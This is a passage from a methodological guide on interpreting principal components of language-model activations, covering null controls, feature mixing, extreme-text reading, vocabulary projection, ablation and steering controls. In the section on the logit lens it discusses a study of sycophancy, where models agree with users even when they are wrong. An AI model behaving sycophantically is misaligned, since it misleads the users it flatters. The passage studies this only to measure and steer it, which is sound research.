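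| 8 billion parameters | 82.8 | 51.3 |

A random walk explains most of the surprisingly low dimensionality of the small models' trajectories. The largest model's trajectory used about 1.6 times as many dimensions as the random walk, which its dimension count alone could not have shown.

The choice of null matters a lot. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) plotted each unit's activation against its rate of change from layer to layer. The paths circled an average of 10.74 times, compared with about zero in shuffled controls. But a point moves right when the activation rises and left when it falls, so almost any fluctuating activation will circle clockwise. Shuffling presumably breaks this link between an activation and its rate of change, so it is too weak a control. Random series as smooth as the real ones would be a fairer comparison.

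Averages at successive token positions also tend to form arcs, because both the topic and the model's information about position change gradually along a text. We can build a null from random series in which positions a given distance apart are as similar as they are in the data.

Another option is to avoid drawing conclusions from PCA plots. *Representations in Motion* (2026) shows these plots for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B but calculates all its similarity and rotation measures from the full activations.

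### When a turning point is real

A curve that resembles a Lissajous figure can still reflect a real event. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) make the best case for this in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained small transformers to continue number sequences generated from a fixed set of regression tasks. Models trained on an intermediate number of tasks first approached a solution that works on any task, then moved towards memorising the training tasks.

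Carroll and colleagues ran a single PCA on the outputs of all their models at 2,203 checkpoints. The paths bent towards the general solution and then away from it. They acknowledge that a random process could also produce such turning points, and say they trust theirs only because another measurement agrees. Each model's error on new tasks fell and then rose again, and its lowest point coincided with the turn in the second principal component. That error is measured on different test sequences and involves no PCA. The timing also varied widely, from about step 9,200 with 64 tasks to step 34,400 with 512. Smoothness alone does not explain why the turns follow the error across models.

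They also tested whether the choice of checkpoints affects the curves. Using only logarithmically spaced checkpoints, which are dense early in training, gave curves similar to those from the full set, but using only evenly spaced ones gave fairly different curves. PCA weights every row equally, so a period of training with more checkpoints has more influence. Anyone who publishes such a plot should try at least two spacings.

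The components' frequencies can also help distinguish real structure from smoothness. In a random walk, each component has its own frequency, and the slowest wave explains the most variance. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found a different pattern in networks that do modular addition. In one network, PC1 and PC2 both had a frequency of 35 and together formed a circle, while PC3 and PC4 had a frequency of 8. Plotting PC1 against PC3 gave a Lissajous curve, but the frequencies were real, since they also appeared in a Fourier analysis of the individual neurons.

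In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei and found that the vectors for successive proton numbers formed a helix in the first three components. They give two arguments that the helix is real. The network kept most of its accuracy when they removed all but the first few components, and the plots had details that smoothness would not produce, such as a split between odd and even numbers.

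The second argument is stronger, because a smooth artefact makes neighbours similar and so can't separate every number from the next. Keeping the accuracy shows that the network uses what lies along those components, but a smooth, ordered arrangement that isn't a helix might work just as well. Changing the shape gives more direct evidence. When Kitouni and colleagues stretched the helix along its axis, the predicted binding energies shifted by a constant amount, and when they widened it, the curves of predicted energy became sharper.

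## Working out what a component represents

A component can pass every test for noise and smoothness and still have nothing to do with the researcher's question. We need other evidence to name it, and each kind of evidence can lead to a different mistake.

### Variance is not importance

Suppose we record two units on equal numbers of code and legal texts. The first unit's average differs by 2 between the domains, with a variance of 1 within each. The second unit has the same average in both domains and a variance of 4, perhaps because it varies with sentence length.

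The gap between the domains adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 2² = 1 to the first unit's variance, for a total of 2. PC1 therefore lies along the second unit, whose variance is 4. It explains 4/6, or 67%, of the variance and doesn't separate the domains at all. PC2 lies along the first unit and separates them with an AUC of 0.92. More texts would only align PC1 more closely with the second unit. PC1 would switch to the first unit only if the gap were larger than about 3.5, when the first unit would separate the domains with an AUC of 0.99.

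Methods that use the domain labels find the right direction immediately. The mean difference, μ₁ − μ₂, is the simplest. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) multiplies it by the inverse of the covariance matrix within domains, Σ:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) gives less weight to directions that vary a lot within each domain. If the activations in both domains are normally distributed with the same covariance, a probe such as logistic regression will find a direction close to the LDA direction when trained on enough texts.

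In the example, all three methods point along the first unit. They differ once the units vary together. The last column below shows what happens if the two units have a correlation of 0.75 within each domain:

| Direction | AUC, uncorrelated units | AUC, correlated units |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Mean difference | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| LDA | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.98 |

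LDA now uses the weights 0.94 and −0.35. The second unit predicts part of the random variation in the first, so subtracting a fraction of the second unit's activation removes noise. This improves detection but makes the weights harder to interpret, because the second unit gets a weight even though its average is the same in both domains. The mean difference is better for describing how the domains differ, while LDA or a probe is better for telling them apart. LDA also needs a reliable estimate of the covariance matrix. With 400 texts and 4,096 units, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so the researcher has to simplify it first.

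Barez and colleagues cite a benchmark in which PCA did worse than most other methods, including sparse autoencoders, at steering and detecting concepts. PCA beats sparse autoencoders in some tests of localisation, but it generally does worse than simple methods that use labels.

Variance is also a poor guide to which directions the model uses. Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, gave six models prompts with five example word pairs, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a question word whose pair the model had to supply. Thirty components explained 40% to 90% of the variance. For each component, they tried to predict the answer word's score from the scores of the question word and the separator before the answer. The fit was good for only a few components, such as component 9 in GPT-NeoX-20B.

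They then altered the last separator's activations along either the three best-fitting or the three worst-fitting components, by the same amount. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and task, the best-fitting components changed the model's answer in 70% to 100% of prompts, and the worst-fitting ones in 0% to 25%. The exception was Gemma 3 27B on products and companies, where the figures were 9% and 6%. All these components were among the 30 with the most variance, so high variance did not make a component important for the task. A good fit doesn't show what a component represents, though, since a component that tracks an example's place in the prompt could fit just as well.

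The largest components often affect almost everything a model does, so testing only one ability can make them look specialised. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, deleted the top two components of a middle layer from the whole residual stream in six models. This removed 42% to 89% of the models' ability to copy a repeated sequence, but it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 3.4 to 8.2 nats. In GPT-2, deleting the top two components removed 87% of the copying ability and raised the loss by 7.0 nats, while deleting two directions derived from the model's weights removed 92% and raised the loss by only 1.6 nats.

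### Why components mix features

Components are always at right angles to each other, even when the model's features are not. Suppose two features have directions 60 degrees apart and vary independently, each with a variance of 1. PC1 lies halfway between them and explains 75% of the variance. PC2 lies along their difference and explains the other 25%, so it rises with one feature and falls with the other. A reader could easily mistake PC2 for a scale with two opposite ends, although the features are unrelated.

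Features at right angles can mix too if they have similar variances. With n independent rows, sampling error typically turns PC1 towards PC2 by about

√(λ₁λ₂ / n) / (λ₁ − λ₂) radians

With 400 rows and eigenvalues of 2 and 1, sampling error typically tilts PC1 about 4 degrees from its true direction. With eigenvalues of 2 and 1.8, the tilt is about 27 degrees, which puts a fifth of PC1's squared length on the wrong feature. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* when they followed components from layer to layer. They compared the spaces spanned by several components instead of matching single ones, because the largest eigenvalues were nearly identical.

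Superposition makes some mixing of features unavoidable, even in two dimensions. For example, if three independent, equally active features point 120 degrees apart, the variance is the same in every direction, so PCA cannot pick out the three feature directions.

If only one of the three features is usually active at a time, the activations form three spokes. PCA doesn't capture this pattern because it uses only variances and covariances. Sparse autoencoders can use it because they allow more features than dimensions, at any angle to each other, with only a few active at a time.

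This method takes a lot of work. *Many Are My Names* used existing autoencoders with about 65,000 features per layer to study how Gemma 3 4B represents the characters it plays. In three layers, 11,755, 31,357 and 26,364 features were active at the chosen tokens. Filtering reduced these to 108, 225 and 196. To label a feature, the researchers generated 72 texts while steering with it, had another model compare them with 36 unsteered texts, and checked the result by hand. For the 529 remaining features, that means about 38,000 steered texts. The filters also removed features that were about equally common in all settings, which limited what the study could find.

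Official autoencoders exist for only some models, and training a new one takes far more computation than PCA. An autoencoder's features can also change with the random starting point, especially when massive activations dominate PC1, as Delisle and Tan found. PCA is therefore still a sensible way to first examine a layer, though a component may not correspond to a single feature.

### Reading the extreme texts

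Researchers usually name a component by reading the texts that score highest and lowest on it. Lu and colleagues interpreted the Assistant Axis partly from the roles at its two ends. *The Language of Approval* (2025), a study of Reddit posts, automates this step for components of sentence embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole texts. A language model receives the 30 highest-scoring and 30 lowest-scoring posts and proposes three interpretations, with quotations from both ends. Asking for several interpretations makes it harder to settle on the first idea. But the model has to propose three even if the component is pure noise, and all three are based on the same 60 posts.

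Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that the sentences that most strongly activate a unit can mislead us about what it represents. They looked at these sentences for unit 221 in BERT's final layer, using three datasets. In Quora questions, the sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase. Each set suggests a clear name for the unit, but none of the names fits the other two sets.

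They then had two annotators look for patterns in groups of ten sentences:

| Source of the ten sentences | Groups | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest for a single unit | 25 | 80% |
| Highest for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% |

A clear pattern among the inputs at one end of a direction is not evidence that the direction is special. Across four datasets, the average unit had about 2.5 different patterns.

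Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of the activations. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences farthest out in any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences farthest out in a given direction differ from one dataset to another. They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

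They also looked for words whose frequency rises or falls steadily along a unit's whole range. They found such a trend for 27% of unit-word pairs in the novels and 23% in the Wikipedia passages. Only 5.9% of pairs had the same trend in both, compared with the roughly 3% expected if the trends were unrelated. Some trends therefore seem to carry over, but most do not.

To work out what a component represents, we can sample texts from the whole range of its scores, not just the highest and lowest. We can then test a proposed name by giving it to someone along with pairs of new texts and asking which text in each pair should score higher. Repeating the test with random directions, without telling the person which directions are random, shows how much of their success comes from the texts.

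### Correlating scores with simple properties

Before naming a component, we should check whether its scores follow text length, position or format. Suppose the scores have a correlation of 0.8 with length and 0.6 with whether the text is code, and length and code have a correlation of 0.75. Length alone would produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 with code, so whether the text is code explains nothing more, although we would probably have called this a code component if we hadn't checked length.

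Comparing 100 components with 20 properties requires 2,000 tests, so the p-values need a correction for multiple comparisons. Even after correction, the property with the highest correlation may only be a proxy for one that nobody measured, such as the source of the texts.

### Projecting onto the vocabulary

The model's last step multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Multiplying a component's direction by the same matrix shows which tokens the component would promote. This method, the logit lens, needs no input text, but it assumes that the remaining layers leave the direction mostly unchanged, which is less plausible for components early in the model.

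In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens on components meant to capture sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. At one end of the top ten components, they found words such as "reasoning", "rationale" and "fact". At the other end, they found agreement words such as "indeed" and "sure", mixed with apparently unrelated programming terms such as "MockMvc" and ".DropDown". They concluded that the components contain noise as well as the intended signal.

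Of the three models, only Qwen produces the agreement words; the programming terms come from Gemma and Llama. Some token always ranks highest, even for a random direction, and rare tokens may rank highest because their vectors are unusual. Projecting a few hundred random directions would show which tokens tend to rank high regardless of direction. We also have to align the signs of several components before pooling their "positive" ends.

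The way Chen and colleagues built the components may explain some of the mixture. They centred the activation differences between 200 pairs of sycophantic and honest prompts before running PCA, which removed any constant shift towards sycophancy. The remaining differences could easily depend on the subject of the question.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless controlled sycophancy fairly well by rescaling activations, more strongly for the part inside the space spanned by the top 100 or 150 components. Honesty rose steadily with the strength of the intervention, with an average rank correlation of 0.92. But 200 centred differences have at most 199 components, so this space includes at least half of them. Chen and colleagues varied the layer, the number of components and the amount of rescaling, but did not test a random space of the same size, so the intervention's success doesn't establish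 that the components represent sycophancy. They make no claim about the mechanism.

### Removing the component

Removing a component shows what changes in the output without it. Liu and colleagues removed the top component at layer 12 of Llama 2 7B Chat while the model answered multiple-choice questions from OpenBookQA, a test of everyday science knowledge. The content of the answer stayed the same in 87% of cases. The wording changed far more often:

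| Effect on the response | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Changed a standard phrase, such as "Sure! Here is the response" | 62% |
| Other rephrasing | 21% |
| No change | 17% |

They conclude that the top component mainly determines format. This is plausible because they ran PCA on the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to choose its first word. In one example, removing the top three components made the model discuss every option in turn, and removing ten had little further effect. The same removals at layers 6 and 20 did not affect the final answer.

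Comparing the removal of a top component with the removal of a random direction is misleading, because a random direction contains almost none of the variance and removing it barely changes the activations. In Wang's six models, deleting two random directions destroyed at most 3% of the copying ability, but we can't tell from this whether the top components are special or just large. A fairer control subtracts from each token's activation a vector with the same length as the removed part but a random direction. All the cautions about ablating units also apply, especially the risk that the replacement value is unnatural.

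### Why successful steering proves less than it seems

Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activations h, giving h + αv. If the model then writes more formally, that does not by itself show that v is the model's representation of formality.

Many other directions could have the same effect. Suppose the later layers use only the first of two units. Adding (1, 0) or (1, 5) then produces the same output, although the two vectors have a cosine similarity of only about 0.2. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) generalise this in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. For small changes, adding αv to a layer's activations shifts the output by about αJv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to those activations. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect to this approximation.

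Their experiments support this less well. They computed PC1 and the mean difference from the same 50 prompt pairs, for five traits in two models. The cosine similarity between the two directions was between −0.54 and 0.32, yet texts steered with either direction scored almost the same on each trait (Cohen's d of at most 0.25). The scores could also be similar because neither direction had much effect, and these effect sizes can't rule that out because they compare the two directions only with each other.

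Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector did affect the scores for the next token, changing them by 54% to 105% as much as the steering itself did. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that this change was smaller than when they replaced the steering vector with a random one, but two perpendicular vectors of length 1 are √2 apart, so the ratio of the first change to the second would be 1/√2, or 0.71, even if the model responded equally to every direction. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the ratio was between 0.67 and 0.73. The experiments mainly show that a trait score is too coarse to distinguish between directions that affect the model.

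Steering can also work by pushing activations far outside their normal range. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered Qwen to put verbs into the past tense and Llama to translate from English to Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 times (Qwen) and 26 times (Llama) as long as the typical change in activations when the model does the task by itself. Vectors the same length as that change had little effect. A study should therefore report the length of the added vector relative to typical activations, and test whether the effect begins within the normal range.

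### Choosing a control for steering

The minimum control is to steer with random directions of equal size, because even these can change behaviour. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the rate of a story category called "social" by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. The rate was 23.7 and 33.9 points higher with the intended direction than with the random one. Without this control, the researchers would have attributed some general disruption to the direction's meaning. The paper notes that one random direction is a limited control.

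*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five random vectors of matched length and also varies how the model has to express its answer. Steering had a large effect with the original answer format, but the effect averaged about zero when the encoding was reversed. A direction that promoted only the meaning of an answer should have the same effect in both formats, and one that promoted only a label should have the opposite effect under the reversed encoding. The average near zero suggests a mix of the two effects.

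*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) adds two harder controls in tests of seven behaviours in four models. One builds the steering vector in the same way but with shuffled labels. The other changes the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector does. The real directions raised the probability of the target answer by 0.124, while all the controls had effects near zero. This is good evidence that the effect depends on the particular direction, but other directions could still work as well.

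Shih and colleagues found such directions in Qwen. They compared their steering vector with a random vector and with structured vectors, which had the same length as the steering vector and also came from real activations. On a scale where 100% is the effect of copying in the correct activations through all the remaining layers, the intended vector reached 54%, the random one 17.5%, and the other structured vectors 61% to 67%. The random control alone would have made the intended direction look special. For a principal component, other components from the same layer are a natural structured control, provided the added vectors have equal length.

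To show that a model uses a value, we need to change the value and check that later steps use the new one. Shih and colleagues did this with models they had trained to write down the state of a puzzle after every move. They changed the internal value of one state and left the written text alone. The models then applied the next move to the altered state in 80% of cases for one kind of puzzle and 91% for another, compared with about 2% after random changes of the same kind. When the researchers swapped the next move for a different one, the result changed to match, which could not happen if the change to the internal value simply pushed the model towards one answer.

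A similar test for a supposed "plural" component would raise it within its normal range and check for several effects, such as "are" replacing "is" and "these" replacing "this". The model should still produce different words in different sentences, as the grammar requires.

### Is the component really one unit?

Some components are little more than one unit with a large variance. To find out, we can look at how concentrated the loadings are. The squared loadings of a component sum to 1, so the largest one gives a single unit's share. The participation ratio estimates how many units contribute:

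participation ratio = 1 / (w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ + … + w_d⁴)

For a layer with 4,096 units, typical values are:

| Component | Largest squared loading | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One unit only | 100% | 1 |
| A loading of 0.95 on one unit, the rest spread out | 90% | 1.2 |
| Ten units with equal loadings | 10% | 10 |
| Random direction | about 0.35% | about 1,365 |

In the second case, a name such as "the formality direction" would describe one unit. We could study that unit with selectivity scores after checking that it doesn't have massive activations. Wang compared the space spanned by the top two components with the space spanned by the two units that had the largest activations. In five of the six models, the closest pair of directions from the two spaces had a cosine of 0.93 to 0.998. In these models, at least one important direction in the space of the top two components was therefore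 made up almost entirely of those two units.

A high first cosine concerns only one direction in each space, so it is not enough to support Wang's description of the two spaces as nearly coinciding. Deleting them could have very different effects. In GPT-2 large, deleting the top two components removed 87% of the copying ability, while deleting the two units increased it by 19%.

Concentrated loadings can also hide a signal that many units share. Suppose 100 units follow the same feature, one with a standard deviation of 10 and the others with a standard deviation of 1. If the others have a correlation of 0.9 with the large unit, that unit gets about 55% of PC1's squared loading, and the participation ratio is only about 3. Rerunning PCA without the unit with the largest loading shows whether the signal is shared. If a component with almost the same scores returns, the signal is spread over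 many units, but if it disappears, the component was mostly that one unit.
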